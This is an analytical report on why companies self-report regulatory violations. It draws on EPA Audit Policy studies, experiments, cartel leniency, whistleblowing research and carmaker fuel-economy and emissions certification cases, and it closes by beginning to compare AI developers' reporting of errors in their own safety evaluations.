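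Ford's claim to integrity is not evidence of its motive, because a company that had acted out of fear would have said the same. In the worked example, a company that cares only about money reports at a 60% chance of detection and keeps quiet at 10%, while an honest one reports in both cases. By February 2019, employees, lawyers and experts all knew about the concern, so Ford's chance of detection was probably closer to 60%, where both kinds of company report. Ford's claim would be much stronger if it also reported errors that only one or two employees knew about and that no regulator was likely to catch, but outsiders would hardly ever learn of the ones it kept quiet.

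## Statistical studies and laboratory experiments on self-reporting

Researchers can learn little from a single case like Ford's about what makes companies report themselves, so they have compared many companies. Several studies have used disclosures under EPA's Audit Policy. Others have examined corporate fraud, price-fixing cartels, and students who could earn money by lying in laboratory experiments.

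### Which companies report themselves to EPA

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, studied about 631,000 facilities that EPA regulates for hazardous waste. EPA gave her a list of the 1,158 facilities of all kinds that had disclosed a violation in 2001, and 325 of them were in her sample, making up about 0.05% of it. Regulators found violations at about 1% of facilities that year.

Facilities that were inspected more often disclosed violations more often. A typical facility with no inspections in the previous five years had about a 0.02% chance of disclosing a violation, and one with at least one inspection had about twice that chance. The chance also roughly doubled in states that waived civil penalties for facilities that reported themselves. Laws that only kept a company's environmental audits from being used against it in court had no measurable effect, perhaps because they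 made it safer to look for violations but gave companies no reason to report them.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, likewise found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. But *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reported no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but that regulators had caught breaking an environmental law in the same period.

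The comparison groups may explain much of this disagreement. Regulators often catch companies by inspecting them, so the 551 caught companies had probably been inspected more often than most, and companies that disclosed would not seem heavily inspected by comparison. Stafford compared disclosers with all regulated facilities, 89% of which had gone five years without an inspection. Her comparison is the better guide to whether a company that expects no inspection will fail to disclose. It does not prove that inspections cause disclosures, because inspectors tend to visit facilities where they expect violations, and facilities with more violations have more to disclose.

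The studies agree more on what companies disclose. In a 2004 study that Stafford summarizes, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations disclosed in every case in the Audit Policy docket from 1994 to 1999 with those that regulators had detected. More than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and recordkeeping. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found that companies disclosed reporting violations under the policy more than serious emissions or permit violations, and that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

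The terms of the policy explain part of this. Because EPA still collects what the company gained, the offer is worth most for a violation that saved the company little money, such as a form it forgot to file. Missing forms are also easy to find. Pfaff and Sanchirico raised another possibility, that companies report small violations as "red herrings" to keep inspectors away from large ones. The docket could not show whether this happened, because it did not record any violations the same companies were hiding.

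### Whether regulators ease off, and whether they should

A red herring would work only if regulators inspect a company less after it reports itself. Stafford tested this by estimating how a disclosure in 2001 changed a facility's chance of an inspection in 2002. Her estimates for a representative facility in each group were:

| | Chance of inspection without a disclosure | Chance of inspection after a disclosure |
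|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No violations found in 1997–2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation found in 1997–2001 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

On average across the sample, disclosing a violation cut a facility's chance of being inspected by about four-fifths. Facilities with poor records benefited most. They were about ten times as likely as the others to be inspected if they disclosed nothing, but hardly more likely once they had reported a violation.

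These estimates are uncertain, though they are reported to two decimal places. The facilities that disclose are also the ones that inspectors visit most, which would bias a simple comparison, so Stafford used a statistical model that estimates both decisions together. To separate the two, the model assumes that the state laws that waive penalties affect a company's decision to disclose but not an inspector's decision to visit. When she repeated the analysis for the roughly 35,000 facilities that produce the most waste, those laws no longer had a clear effect on disclosure, and the drop in inspections was only weakly significant. The 325 disclosures also reflect fewer than 325 separate decisions, because one company's report often covered several sites. The 1,158 facilities on EPA's list shared just 431 disclosures.

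Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. On average, facilities that reported a violation and committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. Facilities with clean records accounted for both results. Among those with a history of violations, Toffel and Short found no sign of improvement and no significant drop in scrutiny.

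That contradicts Stafford, who found the largest drop in inspections at facilities with poor records. Officials may handle air pollution and hazardous waste differently. Stafford also counted any disclosure under any environmental program, while Toffel and Short looked at facilities that had promised continuing self-policing. The disagreement matters for the red-herring theory because Stafford's finding, if correct, means a habitual violator can get a year of fewer inspections by disclosing a minor violation. Toffel and Short's finding, if correct, means regulators can distinguish habitual violators from other facilities and reduce inspections only for those with good records.

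In the final version of their paper, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that disclosers improved both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance, and that the relief they received therefore seemed warranted. The pollution measure is more convincing, because a facility that inspectors visit less often will show fewer violations even if nothing there has changed, whereas toxic releases happen whether or not an inspector visits. Neither measure shows that self-reporting caused the improvement. A plant that hires a capable environmental manager may both report old violations and have fewer accidents, and it might have had fewer accidents without reporting.

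Short and Toffel's later work suggests that regulators should not relax oversight too much. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short studied hundreds of industrial facilities and found that those that committed to policing themselves complied better only under certain conditions. Monitoring the companies worked better than warning them, and an inspection holiday, the reward that Stafford measured, removes that monitoring.

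The evidence on companies' internal checks is also mixed. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) discusses two earlier studies of environmental audits, in which companies look for their own violations. Khanna and Widyawati found that plants owned by large listed companies complied better with air pollution rules if the parent company had an audit program. Evans, Liu and Stafford had found no lasting effect of audits on hazardous waste compliance in Michigan. The results may differ partly because one study measured audits by company and the other by plant. When Evans and colleagues added controls for how companies make decisions in the 2012 paper, the estimated effect of audits changed.

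### Why a disclosure rate is not an honesty rate

All the studies of the Audit Policy have the same gap in their data, because nobody can count the violations that companies kept to themselves. The number of disclosures is the product of three quantities:

disclosures = violations × share the companies know about × share of those they report

Researchers can see how many violations companies disclose, but not how many they knew about. Suppose an industry commits 1,000 violations and discloses ten. Its companies reported half of what they knew if they knew of 20 violations, but only 2% if they knew of 500. An increase in disclosures is equally hard to interpret, since it may mean that companies became more honest, looked harder for violations, or broke the law more often.

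Stafford's figures give a wide range for the share of violators that disclosed. In 2001, inspectors visited about 3% of the facilities in her sample and found violations at roughly a third of those. If the rest had violations at the same rate, about 200,000 of them were in violation, and the 325 that disclosed were about one in 600. Inspectors choose which facilities to visit, so the true violation rate was probably lower. If it was a tenth as high, about 20,000 facilities were in violation and about one in 60 disclosed. Neither fraction measures honesty, because many of the facilities that did not disclose were unaware of their violations.

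Stafford points out that a facility may also audit itself and fix the problems it finds without disclosing them. The Audit Policy could therefore do a lot of good without producing many disclosures.

The same problem affects comparisons between disclosers and everyone else. Facilities that disclosed nothing include some that complied, some that never checked, and some that hid violations they knew about. Toffel and Short found that disclosers did better afterward than a mixture of all three. Their result may help a regulator decide whom to inspect. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if a company that now conceals its violations began to report them, because such a company differs from those that volunteer.

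### Reporting accidents in a laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher knows about every violation, including those that nobody reports. Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, used this to measure honesty directly. They recruited 115 participants at the University of Queensland in Australia, 90% of them undergraduates, to play producers whose work could cause an accident. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose how likely an accident would be, and safer choices cost more.

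For the first ten rounds, participants faced only the chance of an inspection and a fine. In the other 20, anyone who had an accident could also report it and pay a smaller, certain fine. Reporting was voluntary for 59 participants, and after an accident the computer asked whether they would like to report it. The other 56 had to file a report stating whether they had had an accident. The fines and the chance of an inspection were the same for both groups.

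Friesen and Gangadharan set the fine for reporting above the expected fine for not reporting, so a participant who cared only about money would keep quiet unless very averse to risk. Participants reported 10% of accidents when reporting was voluntary and 20% when it was compulsory. Only 4% of participants reported every accident, and about half never reported any.

Under the standard economic model, the two groups should behave alike because they face the same costs. The difference suggests that some people who will readily stay silent are reluctant to write down a false answer. A carmaker faces both situations. It doesn't have to announce that its engineers disagree about a model, but it must send EPA road-load figures for each new vehicle. Once it knows that a figure is wrong, it can stay silent only by submitting a false statement. If companies behaved like the students, annual certification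 would produce some honesty that a purely voluntary policy would not, although participants who had to file a report still lied about four accidents in five.

The students played for an average of about 43 Australian dollars, so their behavior is an imperfect guide to that of car executives, who have more to lose and decide in committees with lawyers present. The students also faced no lawsuits, press coverage or colleagues who might talk, and they always knew whether they had had an accident. In a 2008 experiment described by Friesen and Gangadharan, Murphy and Stranlund studied the harder case of firms that may not know whether they comply. They found that voluntary disclosure could work within a certain range of penalties and when participants had information about their own compliance. Ford still lacked that information when it went to EPA.

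### Cartels and the race to confess

Leniency's best-known success is in antitrust law. Companies that secretly agree on prices form a cartel, and the US Department of Justice spares the first member to confess. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined every indictment and information (a formal charge filed without a grand jury) in US cartel cases from 1985 to 2005. The period includes 1993, when the department made its leniency program much more generous.

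Researchers can't observe undiscovered cartels, just as they can't observe undisclosed violations, so Miller studied them indirectly by modeling how the number of discoveries should change over time. Suppose 20 cartels form each year and the authorities uncover a fifth of the existing ones. The number of hidden cartels then settles at 100, with 20 discoveries a year. If a new policy doubles the discovery rate to two-fifths, the authorities uncover 40 cartels in the first year. The number of hidden cartels then shrinks to 50, and discoveries gradually return to 20 a year. If the policy also deters companies, so that only 12 new cartels form each year, discoveries eventually fall to 12. A jump in discoveries followed by a fall below the old level is therefore a sign that the policy both exposes and deters cartels.

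Miller's tests were consistent with both effects. But they rely on a single policy change, and anything else that made prosecutors more effective around 1993 could have produced similar results. The method also needs a steady flow of cases, which road-load errors do not provide.

Unlike Ford, a cartel member has a reason to confess before its partner does. Suppose each of two members would be fined $100 million if caught, the first to confess would pay no fine, and the authorities have a 10% chance of uncovering the cartel unaided. If a member is certain that its partner will stay silent, its own silence has an expected cost of $10 million in fines. If it thinks there is an even chance that the partner will confess, the expected cost is $55 million (half of $100 million plus half of $10 million). Confessing first avoids the fine but ends the profits from the cartel. Each member knows that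 the other faces the same choice, so mutual suspicion can be enough to make one of them confess.

When a company has an error in its own test data, an employee might disclose it, but there is no cartel partner that could escape punishment by reporting first. Ford could spend five months investigating its employees' concern without the risk of a competitor reporting before it did. A reduced penalty should therefore produce fewer confessions from single firms than from cartels, so Miller's result cannot be used to predict how many carmakers would come forward.

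### Hotlines and whistleblowers in large companies

Ford learned of its problem through an internal channel, and research on such channels mostly concerns large companies. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), by the accounting scholars Stubben and Welch, summarizes their study of the reports that employees make to their own employers about matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. They argue that a high number of reports indicates that management is trying to deal with problems early, rather than that the company is in trouble. In the full study, which they published in 2020, companies with more internal reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits and paid smaller amounts, according to U4, a research center on corruption.

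This is a correlation, and it could exist even if the hotline had no effect. Employees are more willing to report problems to managers they trust, and companies with trustworthy managers may get sued less anyway. The result also does not show what the companies did with the reports. A company that corrected its mistakes would have fewer fines and lawsuits whether or not it told the regulator. The study therefore gives companies a reason to want a channel like Speak Up, but it does not show that such a channel leads to disclosure.

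In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought it to light. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that a court had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. Because such suits almost always settle without an admission, some of the alleged frauds may have been gross negligence or mistakes.

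In about a third of the cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. Most of these disclosures followed a change of managers or a financial crisis, which suggests that companies often disclose a problem when the people in charge did not cause it or can no longer hide it. Dyck and colleagues credited the whistleblower when a company disclosed fraud because a whistleblower was about to expose it. By that rule, Ford gets credit for its disclosure unless it turns out that one of the employees was about to go to the government.

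No group dominated the 152 remaining cases. Employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Dyck and colleagues attribute the employees' lead partly to how easily they find evidence, since they come across it in their work while an outsider would have to dig for it. An engineer who works on road load has the same advantage.

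Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where many frauds cheat the government and whistleblowers can claim 15–30% of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that their employer had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 made employees more likely to expose fraud.

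These percentages are shares of the frauds that came to light, not the chance that an employee who knows of a problem will report it. A company weighing disclosure against silence needs to know that chance. If 100 employees know of frauds and three speak up, the three may still account for a large share of all exposures. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see frauds that nobody caught, or those that a company stopped before the public heard of them. The concern at Ford would have belonged to the second group if the company had settled it internally and said nothing.

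### From factories to a carmaker

The facilities in the Audit Policy studies differ from a large carmaker in who decides whether to report. Evans and colleagues looked at 171 companies that owned several plants in Michigan, 730 plants in all. At about 90% of the companies, either every plant had given the state notice of an environmental audit or none had. This pattern would be expected if headquarters often set the policy, although plants that decide separately could also happen to make the same choice. At Ford, senior managers and outside lawyers handled a concern that might have affected several models. A study that treats each plant as a separate decision-maker is of little use for understanding how such a group weighs a risk to the whole company.

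Ford's disclosure would not have been expected from the finding that facilities disclose more when inspectors visit more. Although Ford deals with EPA constantly, EPA's confirmatory tests seldom expose a road-load error. In this respect Ford was closer to a factory that nobody had inspected in years, and in Stafford's data those factories were the least likely to report themselves. This makes it more plausible that something else, such as the number of employees who knew, influenced Ford's decision.

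Stafford found that a typical factory that disclosed a violation could expect fewer inspections the following year. Ford's disclosure instead led to a criminal investigation and an EPA review that lasted nearly three years. But most of the factories were admitting to faulty paperwork, while Ford said its trucks might burn more fuel or pollute more than it had told the government.

The main limit on comparing Ford with the factories in these studies is that their problems differ in kind. A factory can quickly confirm that it forgot to file a report, but competent engineers can disagree about whether an engineering model gives representative coefficients, and the next coastdown test may change the answer. The factory studies also count violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy. Ford is not known to have sought relief under that policy, so a researcher repeating these studies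 for 2019 might not find Ford in the data. The data would also miss carmakers that resolved a similar dispute without telling EPA, so nobody can say how many have done so.

Corrections to company accounts are a closer parallel. Like road loads, they often involve estimates, and top management has to approve them. *Coming Forward* covers more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, including 170 that voluntarily restated their earnings after wrongdoing. It found that companies were more likely to restate voluntarily under informal social pressure from other firms in their industry, and that formal sanctions from regulators made them less likely to. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that enforcement encourages companies to confess, though a sanction differs from an inspection. An inspection reminds a company that somebody may find the problem, while a company that has already been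 punished may fear that a second admission will have worse consequences than the first. If carmakers behave like these companies, how they handle their own errors will depend partly on how their competitors have handled theirs.

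## Other carmakers with errors in their own certification tests

Ford's 2019 disclosure is one of several cases in which carmakers gave regulators wrong test data. Some companies found their own mistakes, while others admitted a problem only after a regulator tested their vehicles or questioned their figures. The consequences ranged from new window stickers to criminal convictions.

### Ford in 2014 and General Motors in 2016

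The closest precedent is Ford's own correction on June 12, 2014, when it lowered the fuel economy ratings of six models (the Fiesta and five hybrids and plug-in hybrids). Ford (2014) said it had run a coastdown test on the Fusion Hybrid and found that the road load did not match the dynamometer setting. Further tests showed a mistake in how its engineers transferred wind-tunnel results to the road-load model. Raj Nair, then Ford's head of product development, told reporters that the company had updated the model while these cars were in development, according to WardsAuto's *Ford Lowers Fuel Economy Ratings on Hybrids, Fiesta*.

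The corrections fit the pattern expected from a road-load error. The Fusion Hybrid's highway rating fell by 13%, from 47 to 41 mpg, but its city rating fell by only 6%, from 47 to 44. The Lincoln MKZ Hybrid had the largest correction, from 45 to 38 mpg in combined driving. Ford paid buyers of the affected cars between $200 and $1,050 each, and lessees somewhat less, to cover the extra fuel. About 200,000 of the cars were in the United States, so the payments there came to at most $210 million, and probably much less.

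According to EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates*, Ford alerted the agency to the error. EPA then oversaw Ford's new tests and ran its own. There is no record of a penalty.

Ford had already had some outside prompting, though. In 2013 EPA tested the C-Max hybrid after customers complained that it fell short of its rated 47 mpg, and Ford cut the combined rating to 43. Ford had based the C-Max label on tests of the Fusion Hybrid, which the rules allowed for cars with the same engine, transmission and weight class. A later coastdown of the Fusion Hybrid revealed the road-load error, and correcting it lowered the C-Max rating again, to 40. Ford described such coastdowns as routine and did not say when it ran this one. If Ford ran it after EPA tested the C-Max, it did so knowing that regulators and customers were already scrutinizing its hybrids.

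In 2014 Ford also said that it had corrected the process and introduced "enhanced validation tests" for future vehicles. Four years later, its employees questioned the same kind of modeling. Their concerns may have involved a different part of it, but Ford already had reason to know that road load was a risk.

General Motors (GM) made a simpler mistake when it miscalculated the labels for three large crossovers, the Chevrolet Traverse, GMC Acadia and Buick Enclave. The labels overstated fuel economy by 1–2 mpg. Engineers noticed the error in the current labels in May 2016 while preparing those for the next model year. On May 11, GM told dealers in its *Stop Delivery Order* (2016) to hold every unsold vehicle until a corrected label arrived, and said it had informed EPA.

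Korosec (2016), in *GM Is Paying Up For Giving Customers Inflated Fuel Economy Estimates*, reported that GM's labels for the 2016 models left out data from their new pollution-control hardware. A company spokesman blamed a "data transmission" problem, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Following gas-mileage error, new labels on the way for GM's large SUVs*. GM offered about 135,000 customers a debit card worth $450 to $900, and customers who had bought their vehicles could choose an extended warranty instead. GM assumed gasoline at $3 a gallon and 15,000 miles of driving a year for five years, in which case a drop from 19 to 18 mpg costs the owner about $660.

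GM said it acted within days, whereas Ford took about five months in 2018–19. The comparison is a little unfair to Ford, which needed track tests, while GM's engineers could confirm that a label was wrong by recalculating it.

### What EPA found with its own coastdowns

Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had the same kind of error as Ford in 2014, but EPA found it. According to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), the agency ran coastdown tests in 2012 on production vehicles from many manufacturers. Some Hyundai and Kia models had a higher road load than the companies had reported, in some cases much higher.

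EPA then examined the two companies' testing and found that they had run coastdowns only in a range of temperatures at which their cars rolled farther, and had prepared the tires for the best results. They had picked favorable runs from a large number instead of taking the average. In certain cases they had relied mostly on runs with a tailwind, although the test calls for driving in both directions to cancel out the wind. All of these choices lowered the road load, though an engineer might defend one of them as a matter of judgment.

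The companies restated their ratings in November 2012. The largest change was to a version of the Kia Soul, whose highway rating fell from 35 to 29 mpg. Two years later they agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, over nearly 1.2 million vehicles. They also gave up greenhouse gas credits worth more than $200 million and agreed to spend about $50 million on better testing. Until they reformed their procedures, a separate team in the United States had to repeat the coastdown tests without seeing the original data.

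In *Remarks by Attorney General Eric H. Holder Jr*, Holder said that the companies had "flagrantly violated" a basic compact with consumers. But the settlement was civil and resolved only alleged violations. The government did not have to prove, and did not prove, that anyone had meant to deceive it.

EPA's coastdown tests also showed that the 2014 Mini Cooper had a higher road load than BMW had reported. After new tests, the combined ratings of four versions fell by 1 mpg each, but the cars still met the emissions standards. An audit of the Mercedes C300 likewise led to lower ratings for two versions. EPA lists no consequences for either company other than new labels.

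Because of these audits, Ford's chance of detection in 2019 was not negligible, even if every employee kept quiet.

### Volkswagen and Mitsubishi

Independent researchers measured high emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road, and CARB and EPA pressed the company for an explanation. Volkswagen stonewalled for months, as Transport Topics put it, before admitting in September 2015 that the cars had defeat devices. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

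The investigation then revealed a problem that regulators had not been looking for. Software in some gasoline cars changed how the transmission shifted during the test, which sometimes improved fuel economy in the test but not on the road. EPA lowered the fuel economy ratings of some Audi, Bentley, Porsche and Volkswagen models from 2013 to 2017, mostly by 1 mpg.

In Japan, Mitsubishi Motors admitted in April 2016 that it had falsified road-load data. Nissan, which sold small cars that Mitsubishi built, had noticed that the figures did not match its own. An investigation found extensive cheating on mileage data over 25 years, according to Kageyama (2022), who dates it to 2015. The cheating evidently continued after an earlier scandal in the early 2000s, when Mitsubishi admitted to having covered up defects in brakes, clutches and fuel tanks since the 1970s.

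Unlike a cartel member, a carmaker usually has no partner that can go to the authorities first. The exception is a carmaker that builds cars for another company, as Mitsubishi did for Nissan. Nissan had its own measurements and a reputation to protect. Later in 2016 it bought 34% of Mitsubishi and took control of the company.

### Cummins and its internal review

Like Ford, Cummins, which makes diesel engines for Ram pickups, announced a formal review of its emissions certification. The announcement came in April 2019, two months after Ford's disclosure, but Cummins said its review followed conversations with EPA and CARB about certifying the 2019 trucks.

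After the Volkswagen scandal, EPA began testing vehicles under conditions outside the official driving cycles. According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Cummins settlement, those tests revealed inconsistent emissions in the Ram 2500 and 3500. EPA first identified alleged defeat devices in the 2019 model, which "led to further questions". It eventually alleged that about 630,000 trucks from 2013 to 2019 had defeat device software. Another 330,000 had software that Cummins had not disclosed but that did not increase emissions.

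Cummins announced its review about six years after the earliest of these trucks went on sale, when regulators had already begun asking questions. It is unclear how much of the evidence on the older trucks came from the review and how much came from EPA's own work.

In January 2024 the government published a settlement in which Cummins agreed to a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. Cummins also agreed to spend more than $325 million on remedies, according to the Justice Department's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees to*. The company did not admit wrongdoing and said it had seen no evidence of bad faith. EPA alleged that the software was designed to help the trucks pass the tests, but the settlement did not resolve the question of intent.

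### Hino and the dispute over who came first

Hino Motors, Toyota's truck-making subsidiary, says that it came forward voluntarily. Its regulators say that they caught it.

In March 2022 Hino announced that it had identified "potential issues" internally, begun an investigation led by outside lawyers and given regulators an initial report, and that the DOJ started investigating only after that. The Truth About Cars' *Toyota's Hino Motors Confesses to Diesel Emissions Cheating* (2022) quotes the announcement but adds that US regulators had reportedly already noticed inconsistencies. Just Auto's *Hino agrees to settle US emissions charges* reports that when Hino settled three years later, it repeated that it had "voluntarily disclosed these issues to US authorities in 2019".

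EPA's *Hino Motors Clean Air Act Settlement Summary* attributes the discovery to the agency's own confirmatory tests of Hino's engines. CARB's *Hino Settlement Frequently Asked Questions* also credits CARB staff with finding inconsistent emissions data while reviewing Hino's applications. Claims Journal's *Toyota Unit Hino Motors Reaches $1.6B US Diesel Emissions Settlement* (2025) dates the start of CARB's investigation to 2019.

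These accounts are compatible. EPA and CARB may have questioned some of Hino's data during certification, after which Hino investigated, found more problems and reported them before prosecutors became involved. The exact dates in 2019 that would establish this order are not public.

The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* with Hino is the best evidence on how the government viewed the disclosure. Prosecutors and the company calculated a fine under the federal sentencing guidelines, which applied because the charge was a conspiracy that included fraud. They began with the $1.087 billion that Hino had gained. They then gave the company a culpability score, which determines how many times that amount the fine should be:

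- 5 points, the starting score for every company
- plus 3, because a senior person took part in the offense, condoned it or deliberately ignored it
- minus 2, because the company cooperated fully and accepted responsibility.

A score of 6 means a fine of 1.2 to 2.4 times the gain, or at least $1.3 billion. Under the guidelines, a company that also reports the offense promptly, before a government investigation is imminent, gets 5 points off instead of 2. That would have given Hino a score of 3 and halved the range to between 0.6 and 1.2 times the gain. The agreement doesn't include this larger deduction, although Hino was still saying when it signed that it had disclosed voluntarily.

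The deduction might not have changed what Hino paid. Prosecutors agreed that the company could not afford even a reduced fine and settled on $521.76 million, 40% of the minimum. They called its cooperation "exemplary" but noted that it had improved significantly after Hino hired new American lawyers. They also noted that Hino had kept selling the engines after it learned of EPA's criminal investigation.

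Hino's conduct was far worse than anything known about Ford. Hino admitted that between 2010 and 2019 its engineers regularly altered test data, ran tests improperly or invented results for tests they never ran, according to the Justice Department's *Hino Motors, a Toyota Subsidiary, Agrees to Plead Guilty*. The false data covered about 110,000 engines. On March 19, 2025, Hino pleaded guilty, and the court barred it from importing its diesel engines into the United States for five years (Justice Department, *Hino Motors Ltd*, 2025). Hino also agreed to a $525 million civil penalty, and EPA voided the engines' certificates, the largest such action it had ever taken.

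EPA's confirmatory tests worked on Hino because the company had falsified the results themselves. They would probably have missed a wrong road load.

### When a ministry orders companies to search

Japan's transport ministry has asked carmakers several times to check their own records for misconduct. Hino's own investigation later found that the company had answered the 2016 request falsely, according to Net Zero Investor's *Hino Motors admits misconduct in emissions-related testing*. In 2018, Mazda, Nissan, Suzuki, Subaru and Yamaha admitted to falsifying emissions data, according to TFLtruck's *Toyota Subsidiary Hino Motors Investigation Reveals False Emissions Data*.

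Hino's 2022 investigation traced its falsification back to 2003 but missed some of it. According to Toyota, which called the matter extremely grave, the ministry found more when it inspected Hino's premises after the company published the results.

The ministry repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2024, telling 85 manufacturers to check their own certification records after Daihatsu, another Toyota subsidiary, admitted in December 2023 to decades of rigged safety tests. In June it announced that Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had reported irregularities, mostly in tests of crash safety, noise, brakes or engine power. It then inspected Toyota and found problems with other models that the company had not reported.

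A company that receives an order of this kind has to respond. As in Friesen and Gangadharan's experiment, compulsory reporting produced more admissions but not full honesty. Under the orders, companies reported misconduct they had not volunteered, and inspectors found more that the companies had missed or withheld. These disclosures are weak evidence of whether a company would have come forward unasked, so the comparison below leaves out the 2024 cases.

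### The cases side by side

| Case | Who found it | When the company came forward | Was intent shown? | Size of error | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2014 | Ford, a year after EPA tested a related car | Before EPA raised this error; delay unknown | No | Up to 7 mpg combined | None; paid owners |
| GM, 2016 | GM | Within days, by its own account | No | 1–2 mpg | None; compensated owners |
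| Ford, 2019 | Employees | About five months after their reports, before regulators asked | No | Unknown, possibly none | None |
| Mini, 2014 model | EPA | After EPA's audit | No | 1 mpg combined | New labels |
| Hyundai and Kia, 2012–14 | EPA | After EPA's audit | No | Up to 6 mpg highway | $100 million and lost credits |
| Mitsubishi, 2016 | Nissan | After about 25 years | Yes | Varied by model | No US penalty; lost its independence |
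| Volkswagen, 2015 | Outside researchers and regulators | After months of questions | Yes, guilty plea | Nitrogen oxides up to 40 times the limit | $4.3 billion in US penalties in 2017 |
| Cummins, 2019–24 | EPA | After regulators' questions, about six years after the first trucks | Alleged, not admitted | Alleged defeat devices in 630,000 trucks | $1.675 billion |
| Hino, 2019–25 | EPA and CARB, by their account | 2019, about nine years after the first false data; order disputed | Yes, guilty plea | False data on about 110,000 engines | $1.05 billion in fines and civil penalties; import ban |

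### Did self-reporting earn leniency?

At first sight, coming forward seems to have helped carmakers avoid penalties. Ford came forward twice and GM once, and neither paid a penalty. Of the six other US cases (the five in the table and Mercedes), four ended with penalties of $100 million or more.

Nine cases are not many, however. Four ended with a penalty and five without. Suppose regulators had paid no attention to who came forward. The chance that all three self-reported cases would still fall among the five without a penalty is

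5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7 ≈ 12%.

Even that figure is only a rough guide, because the cases are not a random sample but the ones that became public.

Ford's 2014 case and the Hyundai-Kia case are the most informative to compare. Both companies understated road load in the same period and under the same regulator. Their largest corrections were also similar, cutting the combined rating of Ford's MKZ Hybrid by 16% and that of the worst-affected Kia Soul by about 14%. Ford reported its error to EPA and paid no penalty, while EPA found Hyundai and Kia's errors itself and they paid $100 million. Hyundai and Kia had sold about six times as many affected cars, but that can't explain the whole difference, because at their rate of about $85 per car Ford would have owed about $17 million.

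The errors also had different causes. Ford traced its own to one faulty step in a model, while Hyundai and Kia had made a series of choices that all favored them, which looks much more like an attempt to get a good result. EPA may have spared Ford because the company reported itself, because its mistake looked innocent, or both.

The Mini and Mercedes cases suggest that self-reporting does not greatly affect penalties. EPA found both errors itself and, as far as is known, asked only for new labels. A carmaker may avoid a penalty for a small error that looks honest, whether or not it reports the error itself.

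### Do intent and severity explain more?

The worst outcomes are more closely associated with intent to deceive than with whether the company disclosed the problem. Volkswagen and Hino admitted to deliberate deception and were convicted of crimes, and Cummins, which EPA accused of designing software to cheat, paid the record civil penalty. If intent made no difference, the same simple calculation gives a chance of about 5% that all three would be among the four penalized cases.

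In 2019, Ford, Cummins and Hino were all conducting internal reviews and were in contact with EPA about them. Ford and Hino had also both hired outside lawyers before prosecutors opened an investigation. The outcomes for the three companies varied enormously, so announcing an internal review cannot have protected them much. The difference was due either to the order of events, since EPA had probably questioned Cummins and Hino first, or to the facts that investigators found.

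Severity is harder to test because there is no common scale. A label that is 2 mpg too high costs the owner money, while excess nitrogen oxides harm people's lungs. The fines and civil penalties come to about $85 per vehicle for Hyundai and Kia, $1,700 for Cummins and $9,500 for Hino. That ranking is consistent with differences in both intent and harm to health, but Hino's engines powered heavy trucks that pollute more than a pickup, and its penalties would have been higher if it had been able to pay more.

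The two explanations are hard to separate mainly because no company in the table deliberately falsified its data and then confessed before anyone asked. A light penalty for such a company would be strong evidence that disclosure matters in itself. Hino claims to be such a company, but the government did not treat it as one.

The gap is probably not due to chance, because a company that has made an honest mistake has less to lose by reporting it than one whose engineers invented data. Honest companies will therefore be overrepresented among self-reporters, who would receive lighter penalties on average even if regulators gave no credit for reporting. To isolate the effect of reporting, researchers would need errors of similar size and innocence, some reported by the company and others caught by EPA. The public record has only a few of these, and more cases of the same kind as those above would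 not help.

Ford's executives did not need to resolve this in February 2019. Neither the Cummins nor the Hino case was public yet, and the precedents available included Ford's own 2014 correction, which cost the company money but brought no penalty. If the executives believed that their engineers had at worst made an honest mistake, both explanations gave them reason to expect lenient treatment, though the same precedents would have offered little reassurance had they suspected deliberate falsification.

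## How AI developers report errors in their own safety tests

AI companies, like carmakers, test their own products and publish the results. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, run capability evaluations to measure what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. They also run safety evaluations to find out how the model behaves and whether its safeguards work. They usually publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, capabilities and risks, and some also publish periodic risk reports. A developer is in roughly Ford's position when it learns that a result it has published, or relied on under a law or its own policy, may have been wrong.

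### What the laws cover

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*, and the law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes how their developers can comply.

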